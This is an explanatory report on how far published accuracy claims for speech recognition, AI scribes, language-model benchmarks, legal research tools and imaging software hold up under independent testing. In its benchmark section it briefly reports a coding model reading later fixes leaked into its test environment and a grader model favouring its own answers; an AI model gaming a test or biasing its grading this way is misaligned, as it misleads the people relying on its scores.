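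An accent may do less harm when the recording is good. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* tested five systems on laboratory recordings of people from six language backgrounds. The best system got 5.4 percent of words wrong when they read sentences aloud, and the best on spontaneous speech got 6.3 percent wrong. (The measure differs slightly from word error rate, because it also counts added words in the denominator.)

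Error rates vary widely even among similar speakers, so a published average is a poor guide to how well the software will work for any one person. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features* (Wormald and Harrington, 2026) used recordings from an existing collection of 13 young British men, each talking in a quiet room with a microphone around his neck. These are the recordings in which the software glossed over unintelligible passages. Its error rate averaged 9.9 percent, but ranged from 3.1 percent for the easiest speaker to 32.4 percent for the hardest, who spoke fast, articulated loosely and often broke off in the middle of a word.

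Dictation software has the added problem of transcribing while the person is still talking. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti et al., 2026) tested eleven systems between 1 October and 5 November 2026 by streaming 106 English messages to them. On quiet speech, Zoom's product had an error rate of 7.4 percent and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had one of 7.3 percent. On whispered messages, Zoom's error rate was 34.7 percent and OpenAI's was 8.8 percent. Zoom's product left out 28 percent of the whispered words.

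All of those messages came from one reader, which is normally too little evidence to judge a product, but the researchers repeated the whispering test with 107 speakers from a public collection. Zoom's system and three others lost between 7 and 31 percent of whispered words, while six systems lost less than 2 percent.

The software around a model can also affect accuracy more than the model itself. When Mansoor and colleagues put a filter in front of Whisper to remove audio that seemed silent, the error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1 to 51.4 percent. A company's accuracy figure for the model alone may therefore be correct but not apply to the product its customers use.

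### What counts as an error

Before scoring, the leaderboard removes punctuation, capital letters and fillers such as "um". This is sensible for comparing systems that format text differently, but somebody dictating an email has to fix punctuation errors by hand. When Mansoor and colleagues counted punctuation and capitals, error rates on quiet English recordings rose to between 8.8 and 22.8 percent.

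The measured error rate also depends on which transcript counts as correct. ElevenLabs' system normally writes down every false start and repetition. Measured against the script that the speaker meant to dictate, its error rate was 12.8 percent. With a setting that removes such slips, the rate fell to 5.1 percent on the same messages. Neither figure is wrong, but the verbatim transcript is better for a court record and the cleaned-up one for an email.

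In the recordings of young British men, Harrington and colleagues found that most of the wrong words changed the meaning. Many also sounded like what the speaker had said, which makes them easy to miss when checking a transcript.

Numbers and addresses are especially hard for speech recognition. For *VoiceCodeBench*, Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (2026) had 85 people record 300 workplace messages containing 1,482 exact values, such as order numbers, doses, web addresses and computer commands. They accepted harmless differences in format, so a phone number without hyphens passed, but "500 micrograms" for "500 mg" did not. The best of 19 system configurations got 91.8 percent of the values right. Because messages averaged about five values, that configuration got every value right in only 68.7 percent of messages.

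Word error rate was a poor predictor of how often a system got every value in a message right. AssemblyAI's system had the lowest word error rate, 4.3 percent, but got every value right in half the messages. OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had an error rate of 5.9 percent and was one of two systems that got every value right in 68.7 percent of messages. Web addresses were the hardest type of value, and the median system got fewer than half of them right.

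The scoring rule may have affected how closely word error rates tracked accuracy on exact values in this test. In the first version, systems with lower word error rates tended to do clearly better on exact values, with a correlation of −0.73. The second version accepted both the spoken and the written form of a value when counting word errors, and the correlation weakened to −0.28. It also added seven configurations, so the new rule may not account for the whole change.

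The recordings are deliberate dictation with invented values, which probably appear more often than they would in normal work. The researchers, who work for Besimple AI, also did not test people on the same task. A typist who heard "double dash dry dash run" might well fail to write "--dry-run".

### How far parity holds for transcripts

A company can often fairly answer a poor result by pointing to a newer version of its product. The leaderboard's best average error rate fell from 5.42 to about 4.4 percent in 2026, so the call-centre figures from 2020 are a poor guide to current products. A company can also object that the scorers counted harmless variants as errors, or that their reference transcript was wrong. Such problems did occur with the European Parliament speeches.

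None of these replies explains why the same version of a product, scored by the same rules, does so much worse on noise than on music. Errors in the reference transcripts could contribute, since people also mishear noisy speech, but three listeners per clip should have caught most of them.

The claim of human parity is strongest for clear, read English. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* cites a 2015 comparison in which crowd workers got 5.8 percent of words wrong on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The leaderboard uses the same collection, and the best system now gets about 2 percent of words wrong on read speech. Crowd workers are not professionals, and developers could have tuned their systems to LibriSpeech because it is public, but the margin is wide enough that software probably transcribes audiobooks more accurately than most people would.

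It is less clear whether systems match human transcribers on conversation. The best system's error rates of 5 to 12 percent on spontaneous speech overlap with the 5.1 and 6.8 percent that IBM's best human transcriber achieved on telephone calls. Because the recordings differ, the overlap suggests at most that parity is plausible for well-recorded conversation between native speakers. There is no good evidence of parity for noisy rooms or second-language accents. The leaderboard and the Hume test report no human error rates, so a company that claimed parity for such speech would have to measure them.

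All of this concerns whether software gets as few words wrong as people do. Nobody has shown that it matches people at transcribing exact values or at marking passages it could not recognize.

### Three AI medical scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then checks and signs. Scoring the note is harder than scoring a transcript, because a good note leaves out most of the conversation and someone has to decide what belonged in it. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) examined three commercial scribes and measured how much its own definition of an error affected the result.

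The researchers ran 142 consultations through the products and obtained 565 notes. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Two of the scribes received audio. The third, Scribe A, received a written transcript, so it could not make speech recognition errors.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times and flagged 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough for review. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then examined each of the 5,898 and were told to reject any they could justify rejecting. A third model settled disagreements. The 618 findings that remained, many of them duplicates, affected 177 notes, or 31.3 percent of the notes.

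Some of the errors could have hurt a real patient. One note recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer was inaudible in the recording. Another halved the dose of paracetamol. Two scribes described physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. Where a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe inserted "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

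The products had no access to patient records, which in a clinic might have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8 percent.

Fox and colleagues then took 115 of the notes and had Claude Opus 5 review the same possible errors again under a more lenient instruction. It now had to accept an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor. ("Lenient" refers to the evidence needed to count an error, and is harsher on the scribes.)

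| Reviewer | Instruction | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling disagreements | Strict | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 96.5% |

The first and last rows used the same notes, possible errors and reviewing model. Only the instruction changed, and the share of notes judged faulty rose from 28 to 97 percent. Replacing one strict reviewer with another doubled that share.

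Checks by two doctors suggest that the strict count may be too low. One, a member of the research team, upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also accepted all 13 of the possible errors that the strict reviewers had rejected and the researchers had mixed in. The samples are too small to tell whether the strict reviewers had thrown out real errors or doctors tend to agree when somebody shows them a possible mistake.

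The researchers work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in persuading hospitals that scribes need evaluation. They did not use Composo's product in the study, and they published their instructions and all 618 findings. They did not name the scribes, and they withheld the text of the notes, citing the products' terms of service. The vendors therefore have no published results under their names to respond to, and outsiders can rerun the method but cannot check the figure for any one product.

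Error rates in vendors' own studies also depend on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues describe one study in which the share of faulty notes fell from 35.2 to 9.1 percent once the researchers stopped counting clinically reasonable inferences as errors. In another, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 percent of a product's notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2 percent.

The census also includes no notes by doctors, so it cannot show whether AI scribes do worse than doctors. One vendor's study did make that comparison, and its reviewers found invented content in 31 percent of the AI notes and 20 percent of the doctors' own. The vendor was grading its own product by a single yes-or-no question, but the result is unfavourable to the vendor, and it suggests that a fair human baseline for invented content in clinical notes is well above zero.

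## Re-running the scores that language-model companies publish

When a company releases a language model, it usually publishes the model's benchmark scores. Outsiders can buy access to the model, or sometimes download it, and give it the same questions. On simple tests they usually get about the same scores. Larger gaps often come from test settings that the company never described.

### How a score is produced

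GPQA Diamond, a widely used benchmark, has 198 difficult science questions, each with four possible answers. To score a model, a tester sends it each question with written instructions (the prompt), runs a program that finds the chosen letter in each reply, and counts the correct ones. The research institute Epoch AI looked at four programs for this test and found that "basically everyone is doing their own thing". The differences matter little on this test. With different prompts and amounts of randomness, one model averaged between 74 and 80 percent, a range that chance could produce on so few questions.

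The program that picks out the final answer from a model's replies can change its score substantially. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for picking out final answers to school mathematics problems, and one model's score rose from 23 to 57 percent on the same replies.

Scores can also depend on whose servers run the model. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced a chart by the testing firm Artificial Analysis for gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone may host. The model's median score on competition mathematics was 93.3 percent with eight hosting companies, but 83.3 percent on Google's servers and 80 percent on Amazon's.

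A score also depends on how many attempts the tester counts. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs, and eight in at least one of them. It scored 13 percent on a single run and 17 percent when a problem solved in either run counted.

Many newer benchmarks test the model as an agent, for example by having it fix a bug in a large program. Software called a scaffold or harness gives the model tools and controls how much of its earlier work it can still access. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold alone changed the score by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking.

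The choice of grader barely matters for short answers that are clearly right or wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a check in which Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 regraded nine models' answers to cybersecurity tasks after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had graded them. The two graders agreed on 99.6 percent of verdicts, and no model's score changed by more than 0.22 points.

Graders disagree much more about open-ended work. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test built on real scientific requests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was both one of the models tested and one of the three graders. It favoured its own work by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between first and second place, even though it wasn't told which model had written each response.

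Measurement error can be as large as the improvements developers report. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) converted 60 published gains on AI-graded benchmarks to a scale from 0 to 5. The median gain was 0.28 points, smaller than every estimate of measurement error in the study.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that experts wrote for Epoch AI, which keeps nearly all of them secret. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated o3, which it had not yet released, and said the model had solved just over 25 percent of the problems. Earlier models such as GPT-4 had solved less than 2 percent, according to Fortune (2025).

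OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Epoch AI published its own results on 18 April, in which the released model scored around 10 percent.

Chance cannot explain the gap between scores of 10 percent and 25 percent. The margin of error is about 3.5 points either way for the 10 percent score on the 290 problems Epoch used, and about 6 points for the 25 percent score on the 180 problems OpenAI may have used.

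Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, allowed more computing time, or tested on the earlier set of 180 problems. The model had also changed. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI, quoted by Candid.Technology, said the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different set of reasoning tests, also found that the released o3 did much worse than the December version, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

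Computing time probably explains much of the gap. o3 scored 25 percent when it used an unusually large amount of computing time. BusinessGhana points out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matches Epoch's. If the demonstration model scored about 10 percent with less computing time, the released model need not have been weaker to get Epoch's result. But the two tests may have used different problems, so the match could be partly coincidence. OpenAI's headline figure may well have been correct for the test it ran, but it was a poor guide to how well the product customers got would perform.

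OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark, but this was not public when Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch would hold back. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about it. Epoch was still finalising the 50 held-back problems when it published this explanation, so they could not have been used to check the December score.

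Later results give no sign that OpenAI's access to FrontierMath helped its models. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the others. On the hardest tier, it solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent of those it could not. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results cannot show whether access helped o3, but a model that had learned the answers should not do worse on those problems.

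The answer key was a bigger problem. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model gets no credit for a correct answer if the key is wrong, so both o3 scores were probably somewhat too low.

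By September 2026 the corrected version of the hardest tier was nearly solved. OpenAI reported a score of 97.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. Epoch has since built a test from 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes the test, in which a model must prove or disprove each conjecture and a computer checks the proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra scored 3 percent, or two problems. No company can buy early access to the answers, because they did not exist when Epoch chose the problems.

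### The launch scores of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI repeatedly changed the scores in its Astra announcement after publishing it on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. The reported rate at which Astra invented facts in an internal test went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. The reported score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hardest FrontierMath problems went from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83, equivalent to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41.

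OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, scaffold and run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. That could plausibly explain a change of two or four problems. Whether it explains the change in the rate of invented facts is hard to check, because OpenAI's technical document omits the number of items in the test, as two Stanford researchers told Forlini.

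The largest effect of settings on Astra's scores appeared in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation tested the model itself, using two harnesses. The standard one gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort, including these:

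| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent once the model could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, which is a strong argument for enabling them if the aim is to predict what customers will get. Giving every model the same interface, as ARC Prize does, is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

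News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage made this mistake. It gives the fair comparison as 62.7 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for Sol, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize's test also supports a claim of human parity. Before launching the benchmark, the foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median player on 96 percent of levels. The median includes only players who finished the level, so it is a demanding baseline. The result applies to this kind of puzzle, and ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra had reached human-level intelligence in general.

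### How often companies' scores hold up

Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on models from eight companies and found no statistically significant difference between its scores and the published ones for any of them.

| Model | Published score, percent | Epoch's score, percent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 |
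| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used another tester's figure that the company had endorsed. Six of the other seven scores were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference for the seven was about one point. Epoch's scores have standard errors of two to three points, so the comparison could not detect such a small bias in any one model, but it does rule out gross exaggeration on this test. The gap has sometimes been larger. Anthropic reported 65 percent for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but Epoch AI measured 55 percent and attributed the difference to different settings.

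Comparisons across more benchmarks find larger gaps. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the research fellowship programme SPAR, compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent scores for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95 percent confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The bias was similar for American and Chinese companies.

That average may be unreliable because a language model did much of the matching, and SPAR's *How We Built This* lists problems such as a tendency to select model versions that reason at length. The same page describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0.

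In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 100,000 published results. For 98.2 percent of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so there was nothing to compare. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of those the scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold. The threshold does not account for chance, and a difference does not mean the developer reported the higher score. Outsiders would struggle to find the cause of a difference, because for the 180 combinations reported by both the developer and an independent tester, developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test and independent testers supplied 17 percent of them.

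Competitors sometimes try to reproduce each other's scores. *dQwen3.5* (2026), which introduces a family of language models, reports reruns of 18 published scores for similar models. The rerun and published scores differed by a median of about two points. Two coding scores differed by about 13 points, which the paper attributes to different ways of generating or cleaning up the answers. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, reports that the testing firm Vals AI confirmed Anthropic's score of 95.0 percent for Fable 5 on a software-engineering benchmark, and calls such confirmation rare.

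Developers often do not rerun their rivals' models. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on downloadable models. Twenty-two copied at least some comparison scores from elsewhere, and only eight included any evaluation by a third party. Copying scores can give a model an unfair advantage when the models were tested differently. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it compared the model's score of 88.7 percent on a general-knowledge test with rivals' scores, although only GPT-4o had reasoned step by step. Without that reasoning, GPT-4o scored 87.2 percent, according to Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, which notes that OpenAI's caption disclosed the difference.

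A rerun can also reproduce a score that means little if it uses the same faulty test environment. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The Decoder reported that a developer then found that the test environment contained each program's later history, including the fixes, and that the model had read them.

### Llama 4 and the LMArena ranking

LMArena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the one they prefer. It converts the votes into chess-style ratings. In April 2025 Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put the model in second place. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

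Meta's announcement had mentioned the experimental version, but LMArena said the company should have made clearer that it differed from the released model. LMArena then tightened its rules. Meta denied artificially boosting the scores. Yann LeCun, formerly its chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini. But when Epoch reran Maverick on GPQA Diamond, its result was within three points of the figure Meta gave at launch.

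*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers from the AI company Cohere and several universities, found that a few large developers could privately test many variants of a model on LMArena before a launch and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings 17 points apart.

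After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about six points. If a company tests 27 equally good variants, the highest rating will on average be about two standard errors, or 13 points, too high by chance.

LMArena replied that any developer may test unreleased models, that it ranks only models the public can use, and that new votes after release correct early scores that were high by luck. It also rejected the paper's simulations of how much private testing helps. Its defence is reasonable when a company releases the variant that won, because people did prefer that variant and later votes will correct for luck. The defence does not apply to a case like Llama 4, in which the company released a different model from the one tested.

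The paper also criticized unequal access to data. It estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from LMArena's votes, while 83 downloadable models together received 30 percent. In an experiment, training on such data more than doubled a model's win rate on a related test. LMArena objected that the test used an AI grader instead of human voters, so the size of any benefit on LMArena itself is uncertain.

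### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Some companies advertise accuracy without giving a score that anybody could rerun. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations from its research assistant, and Thomson Reuters said its tool avoided hallucinations by relying on its Westlaw database. Both products search for legal documents, then use a language model to write an answer from them.

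Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (released in 2024, published in a journal in 2025). They fixed their design in advance and wrote just over 200 questions. Some were ordinary research questions, some concerned a particular court or recent changes in the law, and some contained a false premise to see whether the tool would correct it. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it described the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support what the answer said.

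| Tool | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 33% |
| GPT-4, without a legal database | 43% |

The legal tools did better than GPT-4 alone, so searching a database evidently helped. But none was close to free of hallucinations by the researchers' definition. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to most of the questions, so a low hallucination rate did not always mean a tool was useful.

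Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not its Westlaw tool, which is intended for case-law research. The researchers replied that the company had refused them access to the Westlaw tool. The company then granted access, and the Westlaw tool had a higher hallucination rate than Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters also said that its own tests showed about 90 percent accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask.

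The objection about the questions is partly right. The researchers deliberately included hard ones, so a lawyer with routine queries would probably see fewer errors. The study also didn't test people for comparison. It tested the products as they were in 2024, so its error rates are weak evidence about current versions.

LexisNexis replied that its promise covered only linked citations, meaning that each link leads to a real document. The promise may well be true in that sense. But a lawyer who relies on a real case that does not support the argument still has a problem, and many buyers would have taken "hallucination-free" to mean that the product would not cite such cases.

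### Claims that a compressed model is as good as the original

Developers often compress a language model by storing its numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run, and then say that its accuracy is practically unchanged. In August 2026, Singh published an audit of 17 such claims from research papers, model documentation and software vendors. One claim did not meet the audit's inclusion rules, leaving 16.

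Two models can get different questions right and still have nearly equal scores, because the gains and losses cancel out. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of the same model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Yet 9.1 percent of the problems went from right to wrong between the first version and the second, and 8.5 percent went from wrong to right.

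A convincing claim of equivalence starts with a margin, the largest difference that the developer would consider negligible. The developer then has to test enough questions to rule out anything larger. Let d be the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right, and m the margin. Singh estimates the number of questions needed as

n = 6.18 × d ÷ m²

Singh intends this to give an 80 percent chance of confirming equivalence if the two models are equally accurate. The actual chance is about 60 percent, because the measured difference can be too large in either direction. Reaching 80 percent takes nearly 40 percent more questions. Across 1,707 public comparisons, the typical value of d was 12 percent. With a two-point margin, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.12 ÷ 0.02², or about 1,855 questions. A one-point margin would require four times as many.

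None of the 16 sources stated a margin, so Singh applied a margin of two points to all of them. Five reported too little to assess. Ten of the other 11 tested at least as many questions as the formula required. The eleventh, the paper that introduced the GPTQ compression method, used 1,838 questions when the formula required 2,010. That shortfall is uncertain, because no source reported d and Singh had to estimate it from similar models. An earlier version of the audit found four tests too small, but Singh withdrew that count after concluding that it had used the wrong margins.

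Most of the tests Singh could assess were therefore large enough by this formula, a better result than the missing margins might suggest. Some might still be too small for a true 80 percent chance. Even when a test is large enough, its results must show that the difference falls within the margin. Outsiders could not check this because none of the 16 sources had released the question-by-question results for the tasks behind its claim. For a benchmark of a few thousand questions, those results would fit in a file of a few megabytes.

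## Testing medical imaging products on patients they have not seen

Companies that sell software for reading medical scans usually back their accuracy claims with a retrospective test. The software reads stored scans from patients whose diagnosis is already known, and the company counts how often it was right. Outsiders can check the result through external validation, which tests the software on scans from other hospitals. Even when tested on the same patients, some products have done about as well as their makers said and others much worse.

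### Two claims to outperform radiologists

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) said in *CheXNet* that their program detected pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". They were researchers at Stanford University, but companies later made similar claims. They trained the program on X-rays from a public collection of 112,120 and tested it on 420 others from that collection. Four Stanford radiologists had independently labelled the test X-rays.

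No laboratory result showed which patients really had pneumonia. The researchers scored the software against each radiologist in turn. They scored each radiologist against the other three and against the software. The score, called F1, combines positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity ÷ (PPV + sensitivity)

CheXNet averaged 0.435 and the radiologists 0.387. The difference was statistically significant, although the best radiologist scored 0.442.

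Two readers get the same F1 score whichever one supplies the answer key, so these scores measure agreement. The published averages imply that the radiologists averaged about 0.37 against one another and 0.435 against the software. CheXNet therefore agreed with the radiologists somewhat more than they agreed among themselves, but this doesn't show who was right about pneumonia. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledge that the radiologists worked without the patient's history or a side view of the chest, and cite research in which up to 15 percent of accurate diagnoses needed the side view.

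Google's claim about breast cancer, published in *Nature* in January 2020, was based on a better reference standard. The paper, *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, used biopsies to establish which women had cancer, and compared the software's results with the decisions radiologists had made in ordinary practice.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the test | 25,856 | 3,097 |
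| Software's lead in sensitivity | 2.7 points | 9.4 points |
| Software's lead in specificity | 1.2 points | 5.7 points |

In Britain two radiologists read every mammogram, and the table compares the software with the first of them. The researchers claimed only that the software was not meaningfully worse than the pair's joint decision. In a separate test, six American radiologists read 500 of the US mammograms, and the software did better than each of them.

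The researchers also trained a version on data from British women alone and tested it on data from the American women. Its lead over the US radiologists shrank to 8.1 percentage points in sensitivity and 3.5 in specificity. This test was an external validation, although Google ran it.

Outside researchers could not repeat Google's study. Later in 2020, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues called Google's paper "a promotion of a closed technology" in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They complained that Google had withheld its code and left out basic training settings. For example, Google's paper did not give the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each training step, for two of the system's three component networks. They argued that if Google could not share the patients' data, it could have released the software's prediction and the correct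 answer for each case.

In *Reply to: Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2020) defended Google's decision. They said that making medical images widely available changes the risks for patients, that nobody had settled who is liable when medical AI goes wrong, and that a trained model might reveal something about the people in its training data. The Batch's *Pushing for Reproducible Research* quotes them as calling the missing training details "of scant scientific value" to outsiders.

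Google had a reasonable case for protecting the images, but a weaker one for withholding the list of predictions and correct answers, which would have let a statistician recompute the headline figures. Somebody checking the system needs the finished software and some new mammograms. The training settings matter much more to somebody who wants to build a similar system.

### Why scores fall at a new hospital

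Imaging programs are usually less accurate on new patients. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 programs tested both on data from their original source and on data from elsewhere. Seventy did worse on the outside data, and 21 lost at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology* (Navarro-Ballester, 2026) attributes such drops largely to differences in scanners, scanning procedures, patients and disease frequency. Specificity often falls the most. A company can reduce the problem by training on scans from many hospitals, but its test set may still not resemble a given customer's scans. For instance, almost all the mammograms in Google's study came from machines made by one manufacturer, Hologic.

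Software can also learn a shortcut, a clue that accompanies the disease at the training hospital but has nothing to do with the disease itself. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained a network of the same type as CheXNet on X-rays from two sources. About 1 percent of the images in the collection used to train CheXNet were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 34 percent of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York.

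Zech and colleagues measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.93 on held-back X-rays from its two training sources and 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana, which was not a training source.

Predicting pneumonia only from which hospital an X-ray came from would have given an AUC of 0.86 on the combined collection, because images from Mount Sinai were much more likely to show pneumonia. Networks could learn this shortcut. A network that the researchers trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9 percent of the time, partly by using details such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. Recognizing New York's X-ray markings does not help a network detect pneumonia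 in Indiana. A test on held-back images from the training hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the shortcut works on those images too.

A test set can make a product look more accurate than it is. Testers often add extra cases of the disease, which often distorts sensitivity or specificity, though it doesn't have to. If testers pick obvious cancers and plainly healthy breasts, they leave out the ambiguous scans that cause most errors. The human baseline may also shift, because radiologists may read scans differently than they do in a clinic when they know that nobody's treatment depends on their answer and they see cancer in half the cases.

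### Breast screening

In a *BMJ* review, *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*, Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021) found 12 studies of AI accuracy. The results depended heavily on how researchers had run the comparison.

| | Large studies | Small studies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 3 | 5 |
| Women | 79,910 | 1,086 |
| Share with cancer | about 2% | 48% |
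| What the radiologists' answers were | decisions in real screening | readings in a laboratory test |
| Systems more accurate than a single radiologist | 2 of 36 | 5 of 5 |

None of the 36 systems in the large studies was more accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together, the screening method many European countries use. Freeman and colleagues judged the small studies to be at high risk of bias.

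Most of the 36 systems were entries in a public research competition and only a few were commercial, so the score of 2 out of 36 is weak evidence about the best products of 2021 and even weaker evidence about those on sale now. The contrast between the columns is more useful, because a buyer can check which column a company's study belongs in.

Buyers can also test a product before they put it into clinical use. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York did so with Transpara, a mammography product from ScreenPoint Medical, and presented the results in December 2025 at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. According to AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025), the hospital expected from the vendor's benchmarks that the software would rate more than 90 percent of the cancers radiologists had found as elevated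 risk and more than 60 percent of healthy women as low risk.

The software rated 73 percent of the 200 detected cancers as high risk and 19 percent as intermediate. The combined 92 percent met the first benchmark, though the margin of error is about four points either way. When the researchers also required the software to mark the right place in the breast, it appears to have caught about 80 percent. This stricter figure is probably the better guide to how much the software would help, because a radiologist who follows a mark to healthy tissue may dismiss the warning.

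Another 200 mammograms came from women whose cancer the radiologists had missed but doctors diagnosed within 18 months. The software rated 36 percent of these as high risk. That would be a valuable gain if radiologists acted on the warnings. AuntMinnie gives no figure for the second benchmark, but says the researchers suggested that published accuracy may not hold at centres that see many women who have had breast-conserving treatment. Surgery and radiation leave changes in the breast that can look suspicious.

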